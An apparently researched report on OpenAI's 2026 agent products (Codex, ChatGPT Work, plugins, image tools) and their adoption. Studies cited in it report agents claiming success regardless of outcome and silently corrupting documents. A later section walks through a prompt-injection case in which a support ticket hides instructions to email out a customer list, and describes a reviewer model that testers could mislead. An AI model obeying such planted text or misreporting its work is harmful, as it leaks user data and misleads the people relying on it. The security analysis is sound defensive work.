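Also on 2 February, OpenAI opened Codex to people on its free plan and its cheap Go plan for a limited time, and doubled the usage limits for everyone else. Free access must have brought in some of the new users, but not all of them. The Financial Times reported in June that most Codex users paid, which means more than 2.5 million people. Even if every user in February was paying, the number of paying users had roughly tripled in four months.

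### OpenAI's study of knowledge workers

On 2 June OpenAI published *The Next Era of Knowledge Work* (2026), a short report that mixes usage figures, stories about satisfied users and advice to governments, such as changing procurement rules so that public agencies can buy AI tools more easily. OpenAI announced it in *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), which appeared under "Global Affairs", the heading for the company's policy work. The report is partly a lobbying document, but it was also the most detailed account so far of what people outside programming did with Codex.

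Knowledge workers made up about 20% of users and were increasing more than three times as fast as developers. People with personal projects, such as hobbies or household finances, made up a little over 5% and were increasing more than four times as fast.

OpenAI did not publish the growth rates, but the ratios between them give a rough idea of who the new users were. Five million users at those shares means about 3.75 million developers, 1 million knowledge workers and 250,000 personal users. For every 1% rise in developers (37,500 people), knowledge workers rose by about 3% (30,000) and personal users by about 4% (10,000). Non-developers were therefore a quarter of Codex's users but about half of its new ones. A million knowledge workers is still few compared with the 72 million that OpenAI counts in the United States alone.

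In a typical week, 72% of the knowledge workers used Codex to produce what OpenAI calls artifacts (reports, memos, contracts, images, PDFs and spreadsheets). They also used it for engineering operations (47%), writing code (46%) and research (41%). The shares add up to more than 100% because one person can do several of these things in a week.

People who are not classed as developers did a surprising amount of coding. OpenAI says they were building small tools they would once have had to request from a technical colleague, such as a product manager's dashboard or a researcher's script for cleaning up data. One of the users in the report, the mathematics professor Taiyo Inoue, had Codex write scripts to update assignments and calendars on his university's course website, which he estimated saved him four to five hours a week. His case fits OpenAI's explanation well, but OpenAI chose the example,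 so it may not be typical.

The figures for the fastest-growing tasks need more caution. Data analysis was up 110% "week over week", research 37% and artifacts 36%. Anything that grows by 110% a week will be about 1,700 times as large after ten weeks, so that figure can only describe a short burst. Most of the data analysis was data labelling (attaching categories to records), which is much narrower than the analysis most offices do.

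### Who counted as a knowledge worker

The June report does not explain how OpenAI sorted its users or how many it studied. A longer OpenAI paper from later that month, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), describes its methods in much more detail. The researchers used an automated classifier to label each Codex request as software development, other work or personal, then gave each user their most frequent label over 30 days. In a check on a small sample of OpenAI's own staff, the classifier put more than 90% of engineers among the developers and more than 90% of sales employees among the knowledge workers.

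The June report uses the same categories, so it probably used the same method. If so, "knowledge worker" and "developer" describe what people mostly ask Codex to do, not their jobs. A programmer who uses Codex mainly to draft memos would count as a knowledge worker.

In the paper's finer breakdown, students and academics were the largest group of knowledge workers on personal accounts, at 7% of Codex users. On business accounts, the largest group was product and project managers, also at 7%. Finance and accounting made up about 1% on both kinds of account, and legal and policy work 0.6%. Many product managers work beside programmers and may well have learned about Codex from them.

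Johnston and colleagues also measured how far each group had moved from ChatGPT to Codex by 11 June. The table covers people who had used either product in the previous 28 days.

| Type of account | Share of people who used Codex | Codex's share of the tokens produced |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Business | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI employees | Almost all | 99.8% |

The column on the right makes the shift look larger than the other one does, because an agent on a long job produces far more text than a chatbot answering a question. The number of users is a better measure of whether people are moving from chat to agents, and fewer than 1 in 100 personal users had used Codex that month. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* emphasises that the number of non-developers using Codex on personal accounts had grown 137-fold since August 2025. Both figures can be true if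 there were hardly any such users in August.

OpenAI's staff provide the strongest evidence for a wider shift. In January its legal and recruiting teams hardly used Codex. By early April Codex produced about 20% of their AI output, and within another month about 75%. Lawyers elsewhere might change their habits as quickly, but OpenAI's employees have no usage limits, and the change coincided with a company campaign that included training sessions. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* criticizes the paper for leaving out whether the company encouraged its staff. That is unfair, since Johnston and colleagues mention the campaign and warn that OpenAI is not a typical workplace.

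### What the usage figures leave open

The Next Web's other criticism, that OpenAI presents no evidence of better work or less time spent, is stronger. Johnston and colleagues do report that people were asking Codex to do bigger jobs. The share of personal users who sent at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. An AI model estimated those hours from the requests, and the figures count users regardless of how well Codex did the work.

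The June report's figure for parallel work, one of its main findings, is also lower under a stricter definition. OpenAI called the move to parallel work the most consequential change in its data because it lets one person direct several agents at once. It reported that roughly 50% of users ran more than one task at the same time at some point in the day. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026), the first news story about the report, gives the figure as more than 60%. Johnston and colleagues counted only tasks in separate conversations that overlapped for at least 30 seconds. By that count, about a third of users outside OpenAI had run two at once at any time in a week.

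A weekly total also doesn't show whether the same people come back. ChatGPT agent had four million weekly users at its peak and soon lost most of them. Codex, by contrast, had grown for four months in a row by June and continued to grow. Together with ChatGPT Work, it had about 20 million weekly users by late August, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026). This growth makes it less likely that Codex is a passing fashion. Figures on how many knowledge workers were still using Codex after three months would be better evidence, but OpenAI's two studies do not include them.

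### Independent tests of office work

*Work Agents* (2026), a survey of research on such systems, sensibly suggests judging whether delegation is worthwhile by comparing the work that somebody accepts and uses with all the effort that went into it, including the time people spend on instructions, supervision and corrections. The figure of five million weekly users does not show how much time those users save.

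The most direct test of Codex on office files comes from Microsoft, which has a commercial interest in the results because it sells both Office and an AI assistant for it. In *Mind the Gap*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 practical tasks from a Chinese national computer exam to Codex, to Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and to models that had to write a program in one go, without running or correcting it. They scored the finished documents automatically against 7,118 detailed criteria. Answers that exam candidates had shared online scored 95.5%.

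| System | Word | Excel | PowerPoint | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one attempt | 30.2% | 55.9% | 23.2% | 36.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 57.4% | 82.2% | 67.0% | 68.8% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.3% | 66.3% | 50.7% | 53.0% |

The same model scored nearly twice as high inside Codex, which supports OpenAI's view that an agent can do office work that a single reply cannot. The agent loop may not explain the whole gain, because Codex also had access to more tools. Codex did best on Excel tasks, as one would expect from a system that works through code.

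Almost all of Codex's programs ran, but many got details wrong, such as the exact name of a style, a colour or the layout of a chart. Some of these errors would lose marks in an exam but wouldn't bother an employer. More seriously, Codex did worse than the single attempt on 23 of the 200 tasks, sometimes because it damaged a document that had been fine a few steps earlier.

Damage of this kind can build up over a long job. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on repeated editing in 52 professional fields. Even the best models of that spring, including GPT 5.4, corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content after 20 rounds. The errors were infrequent but severe, and the models gave no warning. Few people check a contract line by line after every edit, as programmers routinely do with an agent's changes.

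In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) tested a simple coding agent on business decisions. They set up a fictional company in Odoo, business software for managing orders, stock and staff, and gave the agent 20 jobs of increasing difficulty. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent scored above 80% on easy jobs, such as creating an invoice or choosing the cheapest supplier. On harder jobs, it began to break the company's rules. When told to buy only from American suppliers, it ignored the country in each supplier's record and picked companies with words like "American" or "Northern" in their names.

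The script ran without errors, and the agent reported success, as it almost always did whether or not it had succeeded. Ivanov and colleagues explain that a coding agent gets an error message when its code is faulty but usually gets no such signal when its business decision is wrong. The charity treasurer faced the same problem, and an agent that codes better would not necessarily solve it. Their test used models from 2025, and OpenAI has also released stronger models since the two tests on documents, so current agents would probably do better on all three tests.

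A person can supply the missing check, but doing so takes expertise and effort. Andrew Hall, a professor at Stanford's business school, told Axios that he had asked Claude Code to update a paper he had published five years earlier on voting by mail. It gathered new data, ran the analysis and drafted a new paper with little prompting. Hall then hired a graduate student to audit the result, and the student found that the agent had missed some data and miscoded some of the rest. Hall was still impressed, but he concluded that the work needed close supervision by someone at doctoral level. Other heavy users told Axios that supervising several agents at once was exhausting.

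Few controlled experiments have measured how much time office agents save, and the closest ones tested other kinds of AI tool. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), a randomised experiment with tools that turn a written prompt into a design, found a 20% time saving among people who finished the tasks. Product managers saved time on the simpler tasks, while professional designers saved time only on the most complex one. This fits OpenAI's account of people using AI for work outside their own jobs, since the managers saved time on basic design work that they might otherwise have passed to a designer.

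*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 office workers for six months and gave half of them an AI assistant inside their usual programs. The assistant saved those workers time, especially on email, but they showed little sign of taking on more or different work. An agent that finishes whole tasks might change their work more. Researchers at Harvard Business School planned a trial of agents inside a large company, *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, for February 2026. Its registry entry lists the trial as "in development".

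## Image creation and partner apps inside ChatGPT

OpenAI planned to promote coding tools, image creation and partner apps in ChatGPT. Coding tools suit people with work to delegate, while the other two had more to offer everyone else, such as someone who wants a birthday card or a hotel room. By autumn people were making billions of images a week, but in April analysts could not name a partner app that mattered much to the company offering it.

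### What the image tool could do

An image model that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in early 2025 went viral and reportedly brought in millions of new users, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2*.

Its successor, ChatGPT Images 2.0 (21 April 2026), had a more practical purpose. Thurrott's *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT Images 2.0* quotes an OpenAI representative as saying that it should make images usable "for real work, not just visual experimentation". It was better at following detailed instructions, placing objects accurately and writing dense text, which matters for a menu or a diagram. eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation* (2026) describes a thinking mode in which the model could research a subject on the web, plan the layout and produce a consistent set of images. This mode takes longer and is close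 to how an agent works.

ChatGPT Images 2.5 came out on 8 September for both free users and subscribers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) emphasizes that the model is better at editing only what the user asks it to and at preserving those edits in later rounds. Users can draw a rough sketch for it to finish or attach a comment to one part of a picture. They can also start from a template such as "Poster", and share an image with its prompt so that friends can try it with their own photos.

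Templates and shared prompts help people who do not know what to ask for, which was a problem for many users of ChatGPT agent. Shared prompts also let users pick up ideas from each other without any teaching.

OpenAI counted more than 3 billion new images a week in September, including those people made through other companies' software. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. If they had made every image, the average would be about 2.5 each. The real average is lower, and a minority may make most of the images, but image creation is clearly not a niche feature.

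Pictures are also a good introduction to handing ChatGPT a job, because the user gets a finished picture and can mostly judge it by looking. The charity treasurer has a much harder time checking an annual report. It is less clear that pictures lead people to pay, since the free plan includes the tool and every free picture uses OpenAI's computing power.

### Why OpenAI kept pictures and dropped video

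While OpenAI was improving its image tool, it was closing Sora, its app for making and sharing short AI videos. OpenAI released Sora in September 2025 and hoped to build a social network around it. The app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but by January downloads had fallen 45%, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026).

On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced on social media that it was "saying goodbye" to the Sora app, AP (2026) reported. The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown with app closing April 2026* gives the closing dates as 26 April for the app and website and 24 September for the API, which let other companies' software use Sora. OpenAI also ruled out video generation inside ChatGPT.

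Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) linked Sora's closure to Fidji Simo's warning to staff, a week earlier, about "side quests". Her best-known sentence, quoted in full in eWeek's *From 1M Downloads to Shutdown*, does not mention Sora. Journalists applied the phrase to the video app themselves, but the timing makes their reading hard to dispute.

OpenAI cited focus and computing power as its reasons. A spokesperson told TechFinitive (*So long, Sora*) that demand for computing was growing and that the Sora researchers would work on simulating the physical world to advance robotics. ChatGPT would keep its image generator.

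Axios suggested that OpenAI had other motives for closing Sora. It was unprofitable, and it had drawn complaints from celebrities' estates and experts on deepfakes (realistic fake videos of real people), which was awkward for a company preparing to sell shares. The closure also ended an agreement under which Disney would license more than 200 characters and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. No money had changed hands, and the planned investment was less than 1% of what OpenAI raised from investors that month.

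Legal risk can't be the whole explanation, because an image generator can also make unauthorized pictures of public figures. Computing power is a more convincing reason. Ten seconds of video at 24 frames a second contain 240 frames, so a clip presumably takes far more of it to make than a picture. Office workers also need flyers and slides more often than short films, and OpenAI wanted to sell to offices.

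### From plugins to plugin extensions

Nick Turley, who then ran ChatGPT, told an audience in October 2025 that OpenAI "never meant to build a chatbot". He said it had meant to build a "super assistant" but had been sidetracked (Axios, *OpenAI's push to make ChatGPT the new OS*, 2025). He hoped ChatGPT would become a sort of operating system, in which people used other companies' software without feeling that they were in a chatbot.

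OpenAI had been trying to bring other companies into ChatGPT since at least March 2023, when it introduced the first plugins. It added custom GPTs later that year. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT set up for one purpose, with its own instructions, reference files and, if needed, connections to outside services. The design company Canva reported in June 2025 that use of its custom GPT had grown 375% in a year, though without a starting figure, the percentage doesn't show how many people used it.

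On 6 October 2025, OpenAI released the Apps SDK, a kit for building apps that run inside a ChatGPT conversation. *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (2025) lists the first partners as Booking.com, Canva, Coursera, Expedia, Figma, Spotify and Zillow. Their apps could show interactive content between messages, such as Zillow's map of houses for sale. A user could call an app by name, or ChatGPT could suggest one. The apps were not available at first in Britain, Switzerland or the European Economic Area. *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025) announced that OpenAI had opened a public directory and begun taking submissions from other developers on 17 December.

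On 9 July 2026 OpenAI moved everything into a single directory and returned to the name "plugins". OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* defines an app as the connection to a service and a plugin as a package that can contain apps, skills like those in Codex, or both. The directory also includes workplace services such as Slack and Google Drive.

Plugin extensions followed on 29 September. Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, describes them as full apps inside ChatGPT that a user can open from the sidebar and work in while talking to ChatGPT about what is on the screen. Сизов (2026), in *Найновіші функції OpenAI спрямовані на модель магазину додатків*, sees a challenge to the traditional app store, because people could find, open and use software without leaving ChatGPT. This is much closer to the operating system Turley had described.

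OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs and asking their creators to move to plugins. According to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, personal accounts can no longer create new GPTs, and most of the affected large-company accounts will lose theirs on 11 December 2026. One person titled a complaint on OpenAI's developer forum "One Month of Work Leading to a Dead End!" The transition has been easier for companies that built apps with the 2025 kit. OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog* records that from March 2026 they could distribute approved apps as plugins for Codex.

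### How Canva makes a poster in a conversation

OpenAI's presentation of the Apps SDK showed Canva's app making a poster for a dog service business and then a matching pitch deck, according to The Decoder's *Developers can now build and deploy both apps and agents*. Suppose a dog walker in Leeds wants such a poster and has connected her Canva account to ChatGPT.

Canva connects to ChatGPT through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created for linking AI models to outside tools and data. Canva runs a server that gives ChatGPT a list of the functions it offers. According to OpenAI's *MCP server*, each function has a name, a plain-language description and a specification of the information it needs. For example, a function might be called "create_design", have a description saying that it makes a new design from a written brief, and include fields for the type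 of design and the text.

The dog walker types, "Canva, make a poster for my dog-walking business, £12 an hour, with my phone number at the bottom." The model compares her request with the descriptions, chooses "create_design" and fills in the fields with "poster", the price and the phone number. ChatGPT sends this to Canva's server, which checks the request, makes the design and returns a result, perhaps a title, a link and a preview. The model uses the result to write its reply, and the preview appears in the conversation. If she then asks for a bigger phone number, the model sends a second request.

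ChatGPT may ask for a user's approval before it does anything in their Canva account. Since June, users have been able to choose whether an app must ask every time, before any change, or only before important changes.

Operator had to click through a website, while a partner app needs only one request in a fixed format. The model can still pick the wrong function or miscopy a phone number, but it can't make a mistake navigating a menu. However, an app can do only what the partner has chosen to offer.

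The dog walker could also have used ChatGPT's own image tool, which has a poster template. Canva's advantage is that she can keep editing the poster in its software, and the app can use her Brand Kit, a stored set of fonts, colours and logos.

### Do people use the apps?

The app makers Bloomberg interviewed for its March report had received little traffic from ChatGPT, according to PYMNTS's summary, *OpenAI Aims to Improve Developer Experience Around Third-Party ChatGPT Apps*. Some partners found that consumers hesitated to give an AI assistant their card details. Others complained that OpenAI was slow to approve apps and shared little data on how people used the apps. OpenAI replied that it was "still early in building this out" and needed to improve developers' experience.

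ChatGPT had almost 900 apps by late April, more than 500 of them added that month, according to Digiday's *Retailers are rushing to build AI apps*. Dimitri Ewald of Alpic, a French company that builds these apps, said that "adoption and conversion are pretty low", meaning that few people used the apps and few of those who did bought anything. He said people did not even know the apps existed. Ewald earns his living from the apps, which makes his pessimism somewhat more credible. Juozas Kaziukėnas, an independent e-commerce analyst, saw "no visible success story".

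The apps were still hard to find in April, although OpenAI had said the previous October that ChatGPT would suggest relevant ones. Someone who asked ChatGPT for cosmetics advice would not see Sephora's app unless they had already installed it. OpenAI announced suggestions again in July, in *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). *OpenAI ChatGPT 插件扩展升级* (杨, 2026) reports that the company promised in September to improve them.

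Canva has published one of the few figures from a named partner. It announced that people had used its MCP server to make more than 12 million designs in ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot combined between the server's launch in June 2025 and February 2026, a period of about eight months. At September's rate, people using OpenAI's image models make 12 million pictures in about 40 minutes. The comparison is unfair to Canva in some ways, since one design may be a whole slide deck and the image count is seven months more recent. But the gap is so large that there is little doubt people use the image models more.

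These figures all predate the redesign, the single directory and the extensions, any of which may have helped. OpenAI's July announcement gives the number of Codex users but no number for plugins.

### What partners gain and what they risk

Partners can reach ChatGPT's very large audience just when a user wants what they sell. In return, they accept ChatGPT as an intermediary between them and their customers.

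OpenAI first tried to handle the sale as well, through Instant Checkout, a feature that let people buy from retailers such as Walmart without leaving ChatGPT. Digiday reports that several people involved said the feature did not drive sales and that some merchants did not want OpenAI overseeing the purchase. In March 2026 OpenAI scaled it back and turned to retailers' own apps. OpenAI's developer guide, *Plugins*, now requires most partners to send customers to their own sites to pay.

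Starbucks works similarly. In the trial version of its ChatGPT app, released on 15 April, a customer can ask for a drink that matches her outfit, but she pays in Starbucks's own app. This lets Starbucks keep control of the payment and its direct contact with her, but she may abandon the order at the extra step. The traveller who wants three nights in Lisbon would presumably also choose a hotel in ChatGPT and pay on Booking.com's site.

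Companies that rely on subscriptions benefit less from the arrangement, because the same rules allow sales of physical goods only. Spotify or Canva can serve existing subscribers and explain that a feature needs a different plan. They can't sell subscriptions to new customers, sell upgrades, link to a page where someone can buy an upgrade, or show advertisements.

Partners also learn less about their customers than they would on their own sites. OpenAI forbids them to collect more information than a task needs or to reconstruct the user's conversation with ChatGPT. Canva would learn that the dog walker wants a poster, but not that she has just told ChatGPT about a cheaper rival nearby. This protects her privacy, but it also means OpenAI knows more than Canva does about why she wants the poster.

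Ewald told Digiday that retailers build these apps because they see their competitors in ChatGPT and don't want to be left out. Jason Goldberg, chief commerce strategy officer at the advertising group Publicis, thought an app could work as a cheap focus group, because a retailer can see which paths customers take through it. But he did not expect it to bring in much money. He argued that a company has to advertise its app before anyone will use it, and would do better to advertise something on a platform it owns, because OpenAI could remove the app at any time.

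OpenAI can also compete with its partners. Under its rules, plugins should do something ChatGPT cannot already do, but ChatGPT keeps gaining abilities. It can now make posters, and it has had its own tools for documents and slides since September. OpenAI also decides which plugins ChatGPT recommends. If the dog walker asks for a poster without mentioning Canva, ChatGPT may make one itself.

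## ChatGPT Work: the July 2026 release

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI released ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks that uses the same technology as Codex. It can collect information from a person's files and connected apps, keep working on a project for hours, and turn the result into a document, a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a small website. OpenAI also released GPT-5.6, the family of models behind the agent, and a new desktop app for Mac and Windows that day. Engadget's *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related* called the app OpenAI's long-awaited "super app" and mentioned that the Trump administration had temporarily delayed the models.

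### Chat, Work and Codex

The desktop app has three modes. At launch, what a person could use depended on their plan and device:

| Mode | Meant for | Free and Go plans | Other paid plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Questions, searches and conversation | Website, phone and desktop | Website, phone and desktop |
| Work | Research, analysis and finished files | Desktop only | Website, phone and desktop |
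| Codex | Writing and testing software | Desktop | Desktop, with some access by phone |

The new app was a renamed version of Codex. According to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Work agent, GPT-5.6 models now available*, it still looked like Codex and offered the Codex icon as an option, while the old ChatGPT app became "ChatGPT Classic". Free and Go users got Terra, the middle model of the GPT-5.6 family. Subscribers on the more expensive plans could also choose Sol, the strongest, and Pro and Enterprise customers could have several agents work on parts of one job at once.

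OpenAI had offered Operator and ChatGPT agent only to paying customers. With ChatGPT Work, anyone with a computer could try an agent for free, though free users on phones still had only the chatbot.

### A sales report, from request to finished file

Suppose the manager of a small chain of garden centres has to prepare a slide deck on June's sales for her directors. The figures are in Google Drive, and the shop managers discuss their problems on Slack. The stock records are in an old program on her PC that does not connect to anything else.

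She opens the desktop app, selects Work and asks for a deck in the same layout as May's, with an explanation for any shop more than 10% below budget. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* advises people to add any files, state any limits the agent should respect, and tell it how to check the result.

The model divides the job into smaller steps. It reads the May deck and the June figures through the Google Drive plugin. She could have pointed it there by typing "@" and the app's name, but ChatGPT can also choose a plugin itself. A short script compares each shop's sales with its budget and shows that York sold 18% less than planned. The model then searches Slack for York and finds a message about roadworks that closed the car park for two weeks.

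The model opens a trade association's website in the app's built-in browser to find out whether other garden centres also had a bad month. The stock program has no plugin, so the model uses computer use to get those figures, clicking through the program's menus as she would and exporting a file.

She also has to run this job on her PC because it uses the stock program. Work on the website or phone runs on OpenAI's servers and can't open the files or programs on her computer. If everything she needed were in Google Drive and Slack, she could start the job on her phone and continue it at her desk.

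While the agent works, she can follow its progress, answer its questions or change her instructions. When she asks it to email the finished deck to the directors, ChatGPT shows her a card with the app and the proposed action, which she can allow or decline.

She may want the same deck every month. A scheduled task can run once, repeat on a timetable, watch for changes or start when something happens in a connected app, such as a Gmail message arriving. She could have the agent start when the accountant sends the month's figures, but she would have to set up that trigger on the website or her phone, because the desktop app can only display it.

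As with the charity treasurer's report, a script can check the totals but not the explanation. The explanation could be wrong if, for example, a competitor opened near the York shop and nobody mentioned it on Slack. OpenAI suggested in its announcement that people start with a task they already know well, which is good advice because they are then more likely to notice a wrong explanation.

OpenAI's evidence that the agent works consists of success stories. Its finance team cut the time needed for forecasting and the monthly closing of the books from days to hours. A marketing executive at the software company Zapier used ChatGPT Work to review thousands of sales leads a month and found seven figures in potential sales. The Zapier figure doesn't measure completed sales, and neither story includes an error rate.

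### What the agent may do without asking

The garden-centre manager decides how often ChatGPT must stop for her approval. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings for connected apps. Under the strictest, ChatGPT asks before it reads or changes anything. The second lets it read, but not make changes, without asking, and the third also lets it make low-risk changes. The loosest, "Allow all actions", removes approval requests for everything the app supports. OpenAI offers this setting only for particular apps or connections, not as the default for a whole account.

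Actions that may need extra review include sending a message, deleting a file, changing who can see a document, spending money and sharing health or financial details. ChatGPT may refuse some requests instead of asking for approval. The manager can also talk to the agent, but on the website or phone she still has to approve its actions on the screen.

A company's administrator can decide who may use Work, whether it runs on OpenAI's servers or on staff computers, and which websites and plugins it can reach. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* explains how to vary plugins by role, so the accounts team might have one that the shop staff do not. On large-company and university accounts, however, Work was off during a two-week preview and then turned on automatically unless an administrator had opted out, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026).

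In August, OpenAI gave the agent access to more private material. It added a plugin that can read and send text messages from a Mac, and an optional record of a person's activity in selected apps and websites, which ChatGPT can use as context. By default, ChatGPT asks before it sends a text. The activity record is off on business accounts until an administrator permits it and the employee opts in.

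If the agent asks about everything, there is little point in delegating, and people who see too many requests stop reading them. OpenAI's answer is a second model that can approve or refuse some actions in the person's place. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how this works in Codex:

1. The main agent works within fixed limits, for example on which folders it can change. It needs no review for anything inside them.
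2. When it wants to cross a limit, perhaps to use the network or take a sensitive action in a connected app, it has to request approval.
3. The request goes to a separate reviewing agent, along with the conversation so far and the results of earlier steps. The reviewer does not get the main agent's hidden reasoning.
4. The reviewer approves or refuses, with a reason. After a refusal, the main agent must find a safer approach or ask the person. Its instructions forbid it to reach the same result by a detour.
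5. After three refusals in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews, Codex stops the main agent.

OpenAI announced in July that automatic review would also check important actions by ChatGPT Work in connected tools, mainly to prevent it from sharing sensitive information without permission. Codex still has to get permission from the user to control a desktop program by clicking.

### Instructions hidden in a support ticket

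Prompt injection was the main worry about Atlas, and Work can access files and programs that the Atlas agent could not. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) called such attacks "a frontier security challenge" eight months before the release.

Harmonic Security's *Securing ChatGPT Work* (2026), a security vendor's guide, gives the example of an employee who asks the agent to sort new support tickets and update the customer database. One ticket contains hidden instructions to export the customer list and email it to an outside address. The agent treats these as instructions from the employee and carries them out. The attacker doesn't need to break into anything because the agent acts with the employee's permissions, which allow it to open the customer list and send email.

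Several safeguards could stop this. The model may detect and ignore the hidden instruction. If the agent needs approval to send email, the employee may notice the strange address on the approval card. The reviewing model may also reject the action. But a scheduled task may run at six in the morning, when nobody is there to check the card, and because the task repeats, one hidden instruction can cause damage each time it runs. Harmonic Security recommends testing every task by hand before scheduling it and giving it only the access it needs.

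Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that the reviewer stopped at least nine in ten of the dangerous actions in OpenAI's own tests. Testers also managed to mislead it, and the researchers warn that it does not guarantee security.

That is a good result for a last line of defence, but the tests were on Codex, more than two months before Work was released. Even a very good filter has trouble with attacks that are easy to repeat. If a filter stops 99 out of 100 malicious emails, someone who sends a thousand will get about ten past it. Not all ten would succeed, since the model also has to follow the instructions in the email, but even one success may do serious harm, such as leaking a customer list.

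Harmonic Security also identifies two gaps in what companies can control and see. The limits that confine Codex on an employee's computer do not apply to Work on OpenAI's servers, so companies need separate controls there. OpenAI's compliance logs contain prompts and replies but not the agent's actions in other software. In the customer-list example, the logs would not show the theft, so investigators would need records from the database and the email system.

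In its July announcement, OpenAI promises administrators a view of both "conversations and actions", which gives a different impression of the logs. Harmonic Security cites OpenAI's own guidance for administrators, but it has an interest in making the gaps look large. A company could check this for itself by running a harmless task and looking at what appears in the log.

### How the release compared with the June plan

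In June, OpenAI planned to start by promoting coding tools, image creation and partner apps on ChatGPT's website and phone app. The single plugin directory fitted that plan, but the biggest change was on the desktop, as OpenAI had planned in March. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Reportedly Unifies ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas in Desktop ‘Superapp’ Push*, the March plan would have left the phone app unchanged, but OpenAI also put Work on subscribers' phones.

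The July release did not include the second stage of the June plan, in which the model works out what a person wants. People still had to choose a mode themselves. Andrew Ambrosino, who led the Codex and ChatGPT app, explained in Big Technology's *OpenAI's Plans For Its New ChatGPT Superapp* that in many cases OpenAI "can't necessarily tell what you want". He called the release "the start of the superapp".

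Ambrosino's answer is reasonable, since a wrong guess by an agent can cost money. But OpenAI's June plan depended on models being able to guess correctly, and in July the head of the app said they often could not.

Work was also less personal than the agent Thibault Sottiaux had described in June. ChatGPT has years of conversations with some users, which could help it choose a barber, for instance. After some internal debate, OpenAI decided Work would not rely heavily on these conversations unless the user asked it to. But Ambrosino wanted Work to refuse less than other office agents, which he said often block things that a coding agent "can just do".

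OpenAI kept chat as one of the app's three modes, although one of its employees had told the Financial Times that chat was dead. On company accounts, chat stays available even when an administrator turns off both Work and Codex. From 9 July, however, people could no longer start group chats, in which several users shared a conversation with ChatGPT.

### Missing chats and confusing names

Many people who used ChatGPT for conversation disliked the new desktop app. TechRadar's *‘Christ almighty, this is so bad’*, titled after a Reddit user's comment, describes their complaints. The sidebar included scheduled tasks and plugins, but the app showed only the five most recent conversations and hid the rest behind extra clicks. It also lacked custom GPTs and projects, the folders in which people keep related conversations and files. Alex Blake, who wrote the article, had kept his notes on a small-claims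 case in a project and now found them scattered through a long list.

The technology writer John Gruber had praised the old Mac app for following Apple's design conventions. He complained that the new one took up 1.5 gigabytes, more than nine times as much as before.

OpenAI had not deleted the projects that went missing after the update. In a thread on its forum, *Where did my ChatGPT projects go?*, users worked out that they could still open them on the website and in ChatGPT Classic.

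OpenAI fixed the worst of this within a week. On 16 July it brought projects back into the desktop app and put Chat and Work conversations in one list that users could sort and filter. It also changed the menu so that users first chose ChatGPT or Codex and then, within ChatGPT, Chat or Work. Codex kept a separate history.

The product names remained confusing. The old Codex was now called ChatGPT, the old ChatGPT was now ChatGPT Classic, and the new ChatGPT had a mode called Codex. In another forum thread, *Could OpenAI clarify the long-term relationship between ChatGPT, ChatGPT Classic, and Codex?*, a long-time user of both products understood the change but was still confused because apps with the same name gave access to different things on a phone and a Mac. According to OpenAI's *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app*, Classic still gets new models and security fixes, so nobody has to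 switch, but new agent features may appear only in the new app.

Some users defended the merger. They thought OpenAI had to do it eventually because two separate apps had held the company back, and that Anthropic had been right to keep everything in one app from the beginning. Ambrosino said the choice between Work and Codex "does not affect what this product can do", only the experience around it. For example, Codex shows technical details that Work hides.

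His defence is fair, but it does not help people who wanted neither mode. They had opened the app to talk to a chatbot and found that harder to do. M.G. Siegler had warned in June that a superapp for offices could make ChatGPT's purpose unclear, and he was right about the desktop app for the first week.

### How many people use Work and Codex

OpenAI counts the users of Work and Codex together. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026), OpenAI executives announced each new milestone on social media in July. IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) reported the new figures OpenAI gave at its developer conference in September. The table adds Huxiu's August figure and the October figure from 机器之心's summary of Dan Shipper's report.

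| Date in 2026 | Weekly users of Codex and Work | Weekly users of ChatGPT | Agents' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early June (Codex only) | 5 million | Over 900 million | 0.6% |
| 12 July | 6 million | Over 900 million | 0.7% |
| Mid-July | About 8 million | Over 900 million | 0.9% |
| 21 July | 10 million | Over 900 million | 1.1% |
| Late August | About 20 million | About 1 billion | 2% |
| 29 September | Over 35 million | Over 1.2 billion | 2.9% |
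| October | Over 40 million | About 1.2 billion | 3.3% |

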